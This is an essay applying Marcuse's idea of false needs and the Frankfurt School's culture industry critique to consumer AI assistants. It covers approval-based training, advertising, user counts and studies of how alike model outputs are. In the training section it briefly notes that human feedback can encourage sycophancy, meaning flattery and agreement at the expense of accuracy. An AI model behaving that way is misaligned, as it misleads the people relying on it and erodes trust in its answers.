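# Marcuse's false needs and the culture industry critique applied to consumer AI assistants

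## Consumer AI assistants, user approval and the Frankfurt School

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) argued that people in rich societies can take real pleasure in false needs, which particular social interests impose on them and which help to keep toil and injustice going. His colleagues Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno had earlier made a related argument, that film and radio companies had helped to shape the public wants they claimed to satisfy. Both ideas come from the age of broadcasting, but they may also apply to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies train these assistants partly on people's approval of the answers, and the assistants may in turn change what people approve of.

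Imagine an office worker who dislikes writing awkward emails. In January she asks an assistant to tidy her drafts. By March the assistant writes the first draft and she edits it, and by June she sends its text mostly unchanged. Her old emails now seem clumsy and a little blunt to her. She would not go back, and she gives the app a thumbs-up when it asks for a rating. Perhaps she always needed to write clearly to difficult people and now she can. Or perhaps she managed well enough in January, and six months of the assistant's prose gave her a standard her own writing doesn't meet. She would give the same rating in either case, so it doesn't show whether the product met a need or created one.

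Some real users go further than she does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They found people who asked for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending, over fifty to a hundred or more exchanges, and who appeared to use the texts almost unchanged. Some users who had sent drafted messages later expressed regret, in phrases like "it wasn't me". Cases this stark are rare, but they show that approval in the moment can differ from approval on reflection, and a rating taken straight after an answer measures only the first. The office worker, who regrets nothing, is a harder case for a critic.

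### The assistants and how they earn

A consumer AI assistant is a program for the general public that responds to requests in ordinary language. People use one to draft a letter, make sense of a blood test, plan a holiday or have some company. It runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust for conversation. Developers are now adding agents that carry out jobs as well as answer questions. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, described the September launch of Dots, an always-on assistant that works in the background across a user's other apps. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls it an "extension of you" that can learn over time what matters to the user.

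By late September 2026, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A month later, the head of Google's parent company said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Each company counts users in its own way, and outside estimates can be much lower. When Google announced 900 million monthly users in May, the research firm Sensor Tower put the figure at 662 million.

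Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculated that roughly one in twelve weekly users has a subscription, though the total includes business plans, which an employer may have chosen. OpenAI also sells services to companies, charges developers for using its models in their own products, and has sold advertising since early 2026. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. Its system matches ads to the current conversation and, where the country and the user's settings allow, to the user's wider history with ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for a measured outcome. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers, and says that advertising does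 not influence what ChatGPT tells people.

The same announcement describes customers in two ways. Near the top, people come to ChatGPT "with clear goals". Near the end, they come to "explore needs, evaluate options, and make decisions", and ChatGPT helps them frame the decision and establish the criteria. Both descriptions are probably true of different people, or of one person on different days. But an advertiser has more to gain from the second kind of visit, since someone who is still working out what to look for is easier to interest in a product. This doesn't prove that the business model is wrong. A bakery also hopes that its customers will come back tomorrow, and people needed bread before there were bakeries. But an assistant can earn money just as well from a want it helped to form as from one the user already had.

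### Training on approval

Human approval directly shapes an assistant's behaviour through training. After the first stage of training, on text, a language model can continue almost any passage but is unreliable as an assistant. Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person reads a request and two possible answers and picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives each answer a numerical score to predict which one people would pick.

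The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that A is preferred to B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1 higher than B, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the preference model so that it assigns high probabilities to the choices people actually made. If A was ahead by 1 and the person picked B, the model had given that choice only a 27% chance, so the adjustment narrows or reverses A's lead.

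The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so the scale has no zero point below which an answer counts as bad for the person. Two answers that both serve someone poorly still produce a usable comparison. A figure of 73% could mean either that about three-quarters of people firmly prefer A or that everyone leans slightly towards it.

In the last stage, the assistant answers many requests, the preference model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because hard optimisation produces answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore release an assistant that they have pushed towards higher predicted approval. Sharma and colleagues point out that most of the comparison data capture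 short-term preferences, and that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

The phrase "trained on users' approval" is partly shorthand, because the people who make the comparisons are often paid contractors, and the office worker's thumbs-up may never be used in training. Companies now also write long specifications or constitutions, which set out how the assistant should behave, and use models to generate synthetic examples of conduct that fits them. A specification can require an assistant to be candid even when flattery would score better. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, nevertheless write that human feedback still has a central role. The comparison procedure includes no check on where raters' tastes came from, and someone who has read assistant prose every day for a year may well have started to judge by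 it.

### What a rating measures

Much of the argument about assistants depends on four words that people use in similar ways in everyday speech. A need is something without which a person's life goes badly, whether or not she is aware of it. A want is a felt desire. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Satisfaction is the contentment that comes from getting what one wanted or needed.

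People can need something they don't know to want, as sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had identified it. A person can also want a cigarette, prefer one brand and feel satisfied after smoking it, but few would say that her life had been going badly for lack of tobacco. Marcuse used "need" more broadly, so many of his false needs would count here only as wants.

When a user chooses between two answers, the choice records a preference. A thumbs-up signals approval, which usually goes with satisfaction but can also come from politeness or habit. A monthly fee is evidence that the user wants the product enough to pay for it. Showing that the user needs the product takes a further argument about how their life would go without it, which neither the preference model nor the subscription figures provide.

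Sharma and colleagues do not treat losing a skill through dependence as a harm in itself. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters only when the skill was part of how a person sees the world accurately, senses what she values or acts on those values. Writing one's own emails is probably a skill of that sort for some emails, such as an apology to a friend, but not for others, such as a note to reschedule a meeting.

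The distinction between meeting a need and creating one is also not always clear. Suppose everyone in an office starts writing with an assistant, and managers come to expect quick, polished messages. A worker there now needs an assistant to keep her job, and that need is both real and new. A critic who objects to it has to explain what is wrong with it besides its newness.

### The Frankfurt School

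The thinkers who pressed this question hardest belonged to the Institute for Social Research, founded in Frankfurt in 1923, and their circle later became known as the Frankfurt School. Horkheimer, a philosopher, became director in 1930 and had its members combine Marx's social theory with psychoanalysis and empirical research. They wanted to know why the working class had not made the revolution Marx expected, and why so many Germans were turning to the far right instead. Marcuse, who had studied with the philosopher Martin Heidegger, joined soon afterwards. Adorno, a philosopher and trained composer, became a full member in 1938. Most of the circle came from Jewish families, and all were on the left. The Nazis closed the Institute in 1933, and it moved to Geneva and then to Columbia University in New York. In late 1941 the group left for Los Angeles, mainly because they hoped a milder climate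 would ease Horkheimer's heart condition.

On 30 June 1942, at least eleven people, including the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the composer Hanns Eisler, met at the Adornos' home to talk about needs. New Left Review has published a record of the discussion, with an *Introduction to ‘Theory of Needs’* that gives the background. At the time, war spending had the American economy growing by nearly 20 per cent a year. Friedrich Pollock, the Institute's economist, asked whether a capitalism planned and steered by the state could end crises and satisfy the needs of the masses, down to a daily pint of milk for every child. Most of those present were sceptical, but Marcuse took the possibility seriously and it alarmed him. If capitalism could deliver the goods that socialism had promised, people might have no reason left to change it. He asked how this might be stopped, and Pollock wrote down the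 answer as "Don't know".

Adorno called that evening for a historical understanding of the difference between genuine and false needs. Two months later, in theses for the same seminar series, he apparently changed his mind and resisted giving priority to any such division. The distinction now most closely tied to the school was therefore in dispute within it more than twenty years before Marcuse made it famous. Horkheimer and Adorno completed *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which contains their chapter on the culture industry, in 1944 and published it in Amsterdam in 1947. Soon after, they returned to Frankfurt and rebuilt the Institute. Marcuse stayed in the United States, where he worked for American wartime intelligence and then taught at universities. His *One-Dimensional Man*, which distinguishes true from false needs, was published there in 1964 and found a large readership in the student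 movement.

### Popularity as a mandate

Pollock's question is politically important in the case of assistants because user satisfaction can be used to justify companies' authority over what assistants say. Someone has to decide what an assistant will tell people about abortion, a failing marriage or the government of the day, and a few companies decide this for more than a billion people. One justification is acceptance-based legitimacy, the view that wide public acceptance gives those who set an AI system's values the right to do so. The argument is that people who use an assistant approve of it, that by approving of it they accept the values built into it, and that their acceptance gives the companies authority to set those values.

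A company can supply the first premise of an argument that its users endorse its product's values without drawing that conclusion itself. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, CTV News quoted the company's interpretation of the figure: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." This is a claim about trust in a product, and a commentator would have to add further steps to treat it as a mandate for the product's values.

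The view has some appeal. Nobody has to use ChatGPT, rival assistants are easy to download, and the alternative may be a government or a panel of experts choosing values for people without asking them. But the headline numbers are weaker evidence of acceptance than they seem. The News in Data notes that Gemini and Meta AI are built into products people already used, such as Android phones and WhatsApp. Some of their users therefore never went looking for an assistant. A user's thumbs-up on a draft email also doesn't show how she thinks the assistant should discuss abortion.

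A company could fix both faults with a better survey, by showing its specification to a representative sample of users and asking them about it directly. Marcuse's objection would still apply, because it concerns how people came to hold the views they report. If using an assistant has taught people to like what it does, their approval is partly an effect of the product, and the company cannot simply count it as an independent verdict. The approval is not therefore worthless, since novels also teach people how to read them, and people do not dismiss a reader's love of *Middlemarch* just because she acquired it by reading the book.

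## Marcuse's distinction between true and false needs

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) called needs false when "particular social interests" superimpose them on a person "in his repression". He described these as the needs that perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". Satisfying them may be very gratifying, he added, but nobody has to protect that happiness if it stops people from developing the ability to recognise "the disease of the whole" and to see how they might cure it. Marcuse did not think a need was false just because it came from outside the person. Someone who comes to love *Middlemarch* by reading it has picked up a taste from outside, as has someone who comes to want a bigger car by watching advertisements.

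The passage sets three conditions for a false need. Some group with an interest of its own has imposed the need, the need helps to perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice, and satisfying it dulls people's ability to see what is wrong with their society as a whole. Marcuse's false needs include most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun, to consume as advertisements suggest, and to love and hate what others love and hate. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, such as a nurse's need to sit down after a night shift, which no advertiser gave her.

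Marcuse took the word "repression" from Freud, who thought that civilisation requires people to hold back many of their instincts. Rachlis (1978), in *Marcuse and the Problem of Happiness*, explains that Marcuse had already distinguished two kinds of repression in *Eros and Civilization* (1955). Basic repression is the amount a civilisation needs at a given time to keep going, and surplus repression is any beyond that, which results from how a society distributes work and goods. If six hours a day at a factory would supply everyone and the workers put in ten, the extra four are surplus. On this account, a false need helps to keep people working those extra hours.

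### Why pleasure does not settle the matter

Marcuse called the result of such satisfaction "euphoria in unhappiness". He did not claim that the pleasure was fake. A salesman in 1964 might buy a new car every two years, love each one and work overtime to pay for it. If asked whether he was satisfied, he would honestly say yes. But Marcuse's objection concerns the overtime, and whether the cars keep the salesman from asking if he could work less of it. He would be content either way, so his contentment, like the office worker's thumbs-up, can't settle the question. He also can't answer for other people, and Marcuse wanted such needs undone partly for the sake of those "whose misery is the price of his satisfaction".

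"Unhappiness" is the harder word in the phrase, since the salesman feels none. Marcuse sometimes means distress below the surface, as in chapter 3 of the same book, where he describes contentment as a thin layer over "fear, frustration, and disgust". That is a psychological claim, and an investigator could look for signs of it in how the salesman sleeps or treats his family. In the definition, though, Marcuse seems to mean that people are worse off than they could be, whatever they feel, which nobody can check without a standard for how well people could live.

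The argument removes only one defence of a need. It gives a critic no reason to treat enjoyment as a sign that a need is false, although Marcuse's list of examples, with "to have fun" near the top, tends to encourage this.

### Why a need's origin is not enough

Marcuse held that society has always "preconditioned" human needs above the biological level, including how strongly people feel them and what satisfies them. Hunger is biological, but people learn to want rice or bread, at one o'clock and off a plate. If outside influence were enough to make a need false, almost every need would be false, including the need for free speech, and the term would no longer distinguish some needs from others. Rachlis, who defends the distinction against the social theorist William Leiss, grants that every society passes on needs through upbringing, and that if this made needs false, every society that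 is not yet free would produce false needs. He argues instead that the falsehood lies in a double illusion that existing arrangements are rational and that they already give people as good a life as current resources allow.

Even the liberation that Marcuse hoped for would replace "one system of preconditioning by another", so people would have to learn their true needs too. He also denied that preconditioning began with radio and television, writing that people came to them as "preconditioned receptacles of long standing". A critic therefore can't appeal to an earlier self that was free of conditioning. The office worker's emails in January, before she used an assistant, already followed standards that teachers and managers had given her.

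Outside influence alone doesn't meet the origin condition, which requires a particular group to impose the need for its own ends. But a need can meet this condition without being false. Suppose a toothpaste company teaches a town to brush its teeth purely to sell toothpaste. The new need serves a commercial interest, but it also improves the townspeople's teeth. To call it false, a critic would have to show that it keeps people toiling or miserable, and it doesn't.

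Marcuse does not say whether a false need has to meet all three conditions. The colon between the origin and the function in his sentence could mean "in other words" or "and in addition". If he meant "in other words", he assumed that whatever interest groups impose on people in this way also perpetuates toil and misery. If he meant two separate tests, he never said what to call a need that meets only one of them, such as the need for revenge in a village feud that makes everyone miserable without benefiting anyone.

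The judgment condition is looser still, since Marcuse introduced it with an "if" and applied it to the happiness that comes from satisfying a need, not to the need itself. An employee might need a phone by her bed because her firm expects replies at midnight. She knows exactly whom this serves, and she resents it. The firm has imposed the need and the need prolongs her toil, so it looks false, even though it hasn't clouded her judgment and she feels no euphoria.

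On the reading that best fits these cases, a need must meet both the origin and the function conditions to be false, and clouded judgment is the reason that enjoying a false need does not protect it from criticism. Marcuse's wording allows other readings. He also left open whether a need must contribute to all four evils or only one, and by how much. On any of these readings, showing only that a company created a want does not show that the want is a false need.

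### Vital needs and the "last analysis"

Marcuse argues that only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. He lists these as nourishment, clothing and lodging "at the attainable level of culture", so even these needs change with what a society can provide. A dry hut might be adequate lodging in one century and inadequate in another, when the society could easily give everyone heating and running water. Vital needs come first because people have to satisfy them before they can satisfy any others.

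Marcuse also judged needs by "the optimal development of the individual, of all individuals", given the best use of the resources available. In the book's introduction, he rested his critique on two value judgments. The first is that human life is worth living, or that people can and ought to make it so. The second is that a given society has specific possibilities for improving life and specific means of realising them. He thought a critic had to demonstrate the second judgment empirically.

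In chapter 9, Marcuse suggests that a society could calculate the least labour needed to meet everyone's vital needs and leave it enough capital to develop. Suppose, using invented figures, that this came to 25 hours a week for each adult and that people actually worked 40. The other 15 hours would need a separate justification, and wants that served only to keep people working those hours would be suspect.

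Such a calculation could show how much toil a society might do without, but not whether people should spend the free hours on football or chess, or whether someone who spends all 15 of them earning money for a boat has developed less than someone who spends them reading. Marcuse hoped that science would go on to quantify values, but his examples cover only vital needs and the care of the sick and old.

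Marcuse wrote that "in the last analysis" individuals themselves must say which needs are true and which are false, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". While others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer does not count as their own. He also wrote that no tribunal "can justly arrogate to itself the right to decide" which needs people should develop and satisfy, and he called any such tribunal reprehensible. Philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre later accused him of claiming that authority for himself, but in this passage he denies it to everyone.

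Neither a user's approval today nor a critic's disapproval is therefore final. Anyone who calls another person's need false is partly guessing what that person would say under conditions that don't yet exist. Marcuse saw this difficulty and asked how people who have been so effectively dominated could create the conditions of freedom by themselves.

Marcuse suggested, while admitting the idea was fantastic, that if all advertising and indoctrinating media disappeared, people would fall into a "traumatic void" where they could wonder and think, and their aspirations might change greatly. He expected them to find the void unbearable. But their distress would not prove that the lost needs had been true, because he also thought that the more fully people had adopted an imposed need, the more its loss would feel like a nearly fatal deprivation. The thought experiment is lopsided, because he could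 count new interests in his favour and also explain why people wanted their televisions back.

Just before this, he wrote that liberating the buried parts of people's experience "demands repression of the heteronomous needs and satisfactions", meaning those under outside control. He did not say who would do the repressing. The passage agrees with his remarks on tribunals if people repress their own needs, as a smoker does in giving up cigarettes, but contradicts them if anyone else does it for them.

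### True and false pleasure in "On Hedonism"

Much of this distinction goes back to "On Hedonism", a 1938 essay first published in the Institute's journal and reissued in English in *Negations* (Marcuse, 1968). Hedonism is the view that happiness is pleasure. Marcuse defended it against philosophers who told people to make do with virtue or inner freedom, and he agreed that people should enjoy their lives in body as well as mind. But he objected that the hedonists accepted people's wants as they were. The Cyrenaics, an ancient Greek school, held that no pleasure is better than another. The followers of Epicurus did choose between pleasures, but mainly by working out which would bring less pain later.

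Marcuse turned to Plato for a deeper distinction. In the *Philebus*, Plato argued that a pleasure can be false in much the same way as a belief. A man who thinks the last train leaves at midnight, when it left at eleven, really holds that belief, but it is false. Similarly, people can feel real pleasure in something and be wrong that it is worth enjoying. In the *Gorgias*, Plato judged wants by whether they made someone a good citizen of the city as it stood, whereas Marcuse judged them by what a society could become. Marcuse's examples of false pleasures include pleasure in humiliating others, in submitting to a stronger will and in the heroism of war. He wrote that the drives behind them make people "less free, blinder, and more wretched than they have to be".

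That phrase already contains the function and judgment conditions Marcuse set out in 1964, and its last five words add a limit. He thought a real feeling of happiness could sensibly be called untrue only once general freedom had become historically possible. A medieval peasant's pleasure in a feast day would not count as untrue, because nobody then knew how to end famine.

Marcuse was blunter about who can judge in the essay than in the later book. He wrote that people whom society has raised to fit its system of labour apparently "cannot be judges of their own happiness", and he cited plebiscites in which they had voted against themselves. But he expected them to become judges once they had taken control of production, shortened the working day and joined in running their society. They would then confront their own wants and could reject some as bad. By 1964 he no longer saw the working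 class as the force that would bring this about, so there was no obvious way to reach the "last analysis".

Marcuse had also changed his mind about the effects of pleasure. In 1938 he thought that any growth in enjoyment would endanger the discipline on which the economy relied. By 1964 people had more goods without losing that discipline, and he now wrote that pleasure adjusted to the existing society "generates submission". This later claim is less obvious and harder to establish, because it requires explaining how people who get more of what they want become less inclined to demand anything different.

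### Addiction, mistakes, manipulation and sour grapes

Marcuse's false needs differ from addictions. A person with a false need identifies with it and "finds himself" in satisfying it, while an addict often hates the craving and wants to be rid of it. False needs are also imposed by social interests, whereas someone can become addicted to a plant from his own garden. The two can coincide, as when a tobacco company has won over a smoker who is proud of his brand.

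Ordinary mistakes are easier to tell apart from false needs. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold wants to be well but is wrong about what will help, and a doctor's explanation should correct the mistake. Information does less to correct a false need, because the error is about what is worth wanting. Careful planning doesn't remove it either. In the 1938 essay, Marcuse wrote that a person who gives up a pleasure today for a safer one tomorrow may merely be choosing "the better false happiness".

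Manipulation can implant a false need, but it can also serve a true one, as when a parent hides vegetables in a pasta sauce. A false need can also outlast the manipulator. Marcuse observed that people spontaneously reproduce needs that were imposed on them, which he took as evidence of how well the controls had worked.

The closest concept to false needs is the adaptive preference, which the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster developed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People with adaptive preferences have unknowingly reduced their wants to what they can get. Marcuse described something similar in 1938, when he wrote that workers' wants appear only in a "stunted form" that the existing society can normally satisfy.

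Marcuse's false needs differ from Elster's adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. Nobody has to impose an adaptive preference or profit from it. A runner who loses interest in marathons after a knee injury has an adaptive preference but not a false need. Many of the false needs Marcuse described in 1964 involve wanting more, as when a salesman who can have this year's car also wants next year's. Both things can happen to one person. An employee whose firm has never offered a shorter week may stop wanting one and start wanting a better kitchen. Elster's idea explains the first change, and Marcuse's might explain the second.

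### The car, the hi-fi and the television programme

Marcuse's best case is the car. In chapter 9, he imagines driving a new one and enjoying its shine and power. Then he thinks that it will soon need repairs, that its size is idiotic and that he won't find anywhere to park. He knows that the big manufacturers decide how it looks and how soon it wears out, and he feels cheated. But he tells himself that other people have to live too and that "we have it much better than before", and his irritation gives way to a rather pleasant feeling. The manufacturers have shaped his want, which keeps him in what he calls the rat race of catching up with his peers and with planned obsolescence. He has talked himself out of his own objection, so he meets the judgment condition even though he has all the relevant facts.

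The idea of a false need fits the wish to own a new and oversized car. But a woman in a suburb without buses needs a car to get to work, and it would be strange to blame her wants for a problem caused by the layout of the town. Whether the need for a car is false depends on which need the critic means, and Marcuse himself doubted that anyone could separate the car as a nuisance from the car as a convenience.

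Marcuse says much less to support the claim that the need for a hi-fi is false. He lists the hi-fi with split-level homes and kitchen equipment among the things in which people "find their soul", which shows at most that they are attached to it. To show that the need is false, he would also have to argue that people work longer hours to buy a hi-fi, or that listening to it keeps them from thinking about their situation. Neither seems likely of someone who keeps the same set for twenty years.

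Marcuse argued that when a worker and his boss enjoy the same television programme, this shows only that they share needs that help to preserve the existing order, not that classes have disappeared. He was right that sharing a favourite programme does not change either man's pay or authority. But to show that it helps to preserve these differences, he would need evidence that watching makes the worker less likely to notice or object to them. In his introduction, Marcuse suggests that the most telling evidence may come from watching television or listening to AM radio for an hour at a time over a couple of days, without switching off the commercials. A reader who did this would learn very little about how the programmes affect the worker, despite learning a good deal about the programmes themselves.

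### A taught love of music

A girl who takes violin lessons paid for by her town might come to need an hour of Bach every day, though she would never have cared for his music otherwise. Other people have clearly shaped this need, but it doesn't make her easier to rule or stop her noticing anything about the town. It meets none of the three conditions, so it isn't false. It isn't vital either, and calling it true means predicting that she would still affirm it if she were free to give her own answer. Until she is, Marcuse's definitions leave the need unclassified, and the same is probably true of many everyday tastes.

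In chapter 3 of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse responds to the complaint that Bach has become background music in the kitchen. He thought it good that almost everyone could have the fine arts by turning a knob, but he believed that the works had lost their power to challenge the existing world by showing a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse* traces this worry to a 1937 essay, where he argued that art can open a space for criticism but can also offer people inner happiness in place of the better life they might have demanded.

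The girl might grow up and take a job in a warehouse, where the managers discover that playing Bach over the loudspeakers keeps the staff calm through unpaid overtime. She loves the music as she did before, but that love now helps to prolong her toil. If function alone made a need false, the managers' decision would have made hers false. If origin counts as well, her need is still not false, since nobody taught her to love Bach in order to keep her at work. It seems fairer to accept the second answer and say that the managers are exploiting her need. But a critic who does so has to find out where each need came from as well as what it does.

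## Standardised products and the appearance of individuality

Marcuse started by asking where people's needs came from and what they did. His colleagues Adorno and Horkheimer had started from the products twenty years earlier. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), they described films, radio and magazines as a system "uniform as a whole and in every part" that still left its customers feeling that they chose for themselves. They called commercially planned mass culture the "culture industry" to deny that it arises from the masses.

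Horkheimer and Adorno argued that the parts of films were interchangeable, not that all films had the same plot. The hero's brief disgrace, or the star's rough way with the woman who loves him, could go into many different scripts without changing anything else, and a viewer could tell from the opening how the film would end. In a 1941 essay on popular music, Adorno had contrasted this interchangeability with Beethoven's work, in which a theme gets its sense from its place in the movement.

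Adorno and Horkheimer thought that the visible differences between similar products, such as A and B films or cheap and expensive magazines, served mainly for "classifying, organising, and labelling consumers". The industry makes something for every type of customer, and each customer picks what it made for people like him and mistakes this for his own taste. They thought any child keen on cars could see that the difference between Chrysler's range and General Motors' was basically illusory.

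Standardised products also save the customer effort. Kant used "schema" for the rule by which the mind fits what it senses to a general concept, as when someone recognises a dog of an unfamiliar breed. Adorno and Horkheimer applied the idea rather loosely to all ordering of experience, and wrote that the industry's main service to the customer is "to do his schematising for him". For example, a viewer who knows within minutes which character will be punished and which forgiven doesn't have to work out what either deserves.

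Pseudo-individuality is minor variation that makes a standardised product, or the person who consumes it, look unique. Adorno's 1941 essay describes it as giving mass production "the halo of free choice". The examples in the 1944 chapter are a jazz improvisation that fits a standard pattern and a film star whose hair curls over one eye to show her originality. The chapter likens such individuals to Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre. The comparison is less damning than intended, because those small differences determine which key opens which lock.

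### The charge of snobbery

Critics have long replied that this is two émigrés' dislike of jazz and Hollywood, passed off as social theory. They have ample evidence in the text, where Horkheimer and Adorno call the industry's output rubbish, portray a jazz musician who can't play a simple Beethoven minuet without syncopating it, and complain that the public wants Donald Duck instead of Betty Boop. The two picked their own examples and interviewed no listeners. While they were writing, musicians in New York were developing bebop, which is hard to describe as fitting ready-made parts into a formula.

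The best defence is that the argument concerns how people make and use works and does not depend on ranking them. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that "what is significant is not vulgarity, stupidity, and lack of polish", and that light art as such is not a decadent form. They found the Budapest String Quartet's style as uniform and sugary as that of the dance-band leader Guy Lombardo. Polish therefore does not determine whether a product fits their description.

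This defence makes a claim about how products are made and used, so it needs evidence about both. A shared form isn't enough, because that standard would also condemn the sonnet and the twelve-bar blues. The evidence has to show that the parts are interchangeable and that the audience has nothing left to work out. Researchers can look for both in AI assistants without judging the quality of the prose, so the critique could still apply even though readers often rate that prose above what people write.

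### Whether different models give different answers

Most studies of sameness rely on one measurement. A program converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

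Answers whose embeddings point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Even with settings that favour variety, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

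These figures are less dramatic than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do repeat themselves, but with this fairer comparison the excess is two- or threefold.

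The original study also didn't ask any people for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, but they note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The models may be repeating a human habit. When the researchers tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

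*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. In one test, 102 people and a set of models listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. Individually, the models' lists were about as original as the people's. But the lists from seven models by seven different developers were on average 0.46 apart on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.74 for the people's lists. The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers counted only one-word answers, which removes most differences of style. This is the clearest evidence that models are more alike than people are, although the models date from 2024 and the tests are very different from asking for advice about a marriage.

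Wenger and Kenett also compared five models from Meta's Llama family with one another. They were 0.44 apart, almost as far apart as models from unrelated companies. The sample was small, but someone who switched assistants in search of fresh ideas might have found as little real difference as Horkheimer and Adorno saw between Chrysler and General Motors cars.

A user cannot easily notice this sameness, because it shows only when different people's answers are compared, and she sees only her own. If she likes the river metaphor, she gives it a thumbs-up, and so may a million others. Their approval is sincere, but it does not measure how varied the answers are.

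Training for approval may even reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers and compared their ratings with preference models' scores. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people thought the answers about equally good, or disagreed about them. If three answers are equally popular and the preference model scores one slightly higher, training will push the assistant towards that one. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether this causes the repetition, and they list other possible causes, including overlapping training data.

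Some of the lost variety is easy to recover by changing the prompt. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, which raised the average distance between the models' lists from 0.46 to 0.58. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its metaphors more varied. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the added variety may therefore have been in the wording.

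### What happens to people who write with them

People who use similar models do not necessarily write alike, since they bring their own material and can reject the models' suggestions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments on the question. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could draw on a model's ideas produced better stories, but the stories were also more like one another.

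In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of a very short story into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, and gave each stage to a different person or a fresh copy of a model. Independent readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones (5.1 against 4.4 out of 7). But the all-human stories were far more varied, with an average distance of 0.53 between stories on the same prompt, against 0.19 for the all-AI stories. Given a prompt about a machine becoming conscious, two all-AI stories, written separately, both featured a researcher who treats the machine as compensation for his lost daughter. One all-human story was about an AI waking happily into consciousness, and another was about scientists who were afraid that an AI would become conscious.

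When revising a story, people often cut an element or changed its role, for example by saving a character who had fallen from a cliff in the previous version. The model mostly reworded the text or added detail without changing the plot. This resembles Adorno and Horkheimer's account of products that vary in detail but keep the same structure, although the model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, is now several generations old.

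In a further experiment, Li and colleagues put people at just one stage of an otherwise automated chain, which bears directly on schematising.

| Who did what | Average distance between final stories |
|---|---|
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| AI planned, a person drafted, AI revised | 0.28 |
| AI wrote and revised, people commented | 0.21 |
| AI planned, drafted and reviewed, people revised | 0.40 |

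The stories were no more varied when people only commented than when the AI did everything. They were much more varied when people wrote the plan, and this effect lasted through two rounds of AI revision without a clear loss of quality. They were even more varied when people revised last, but those stories had the lowest average rating for creativity. Variety seems to depend less on how much text a person contributes than on whether they decide what the text will be about or make the final revisions.

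The office worker described at the start goes through roughly these stages. In March the assistant drafts and she revises, which preserved the most variety in the experiment. By June she reads its draft and sends it. She still supplies the occasion and perhaps the main point ("say no, but nicely"), so she has not handed over all the planning. But the assistant's draft now determines what comes first, what counts as a reason and how much regret to express, and when she apologises to a friend, those choices are most of what the friend wants from her.

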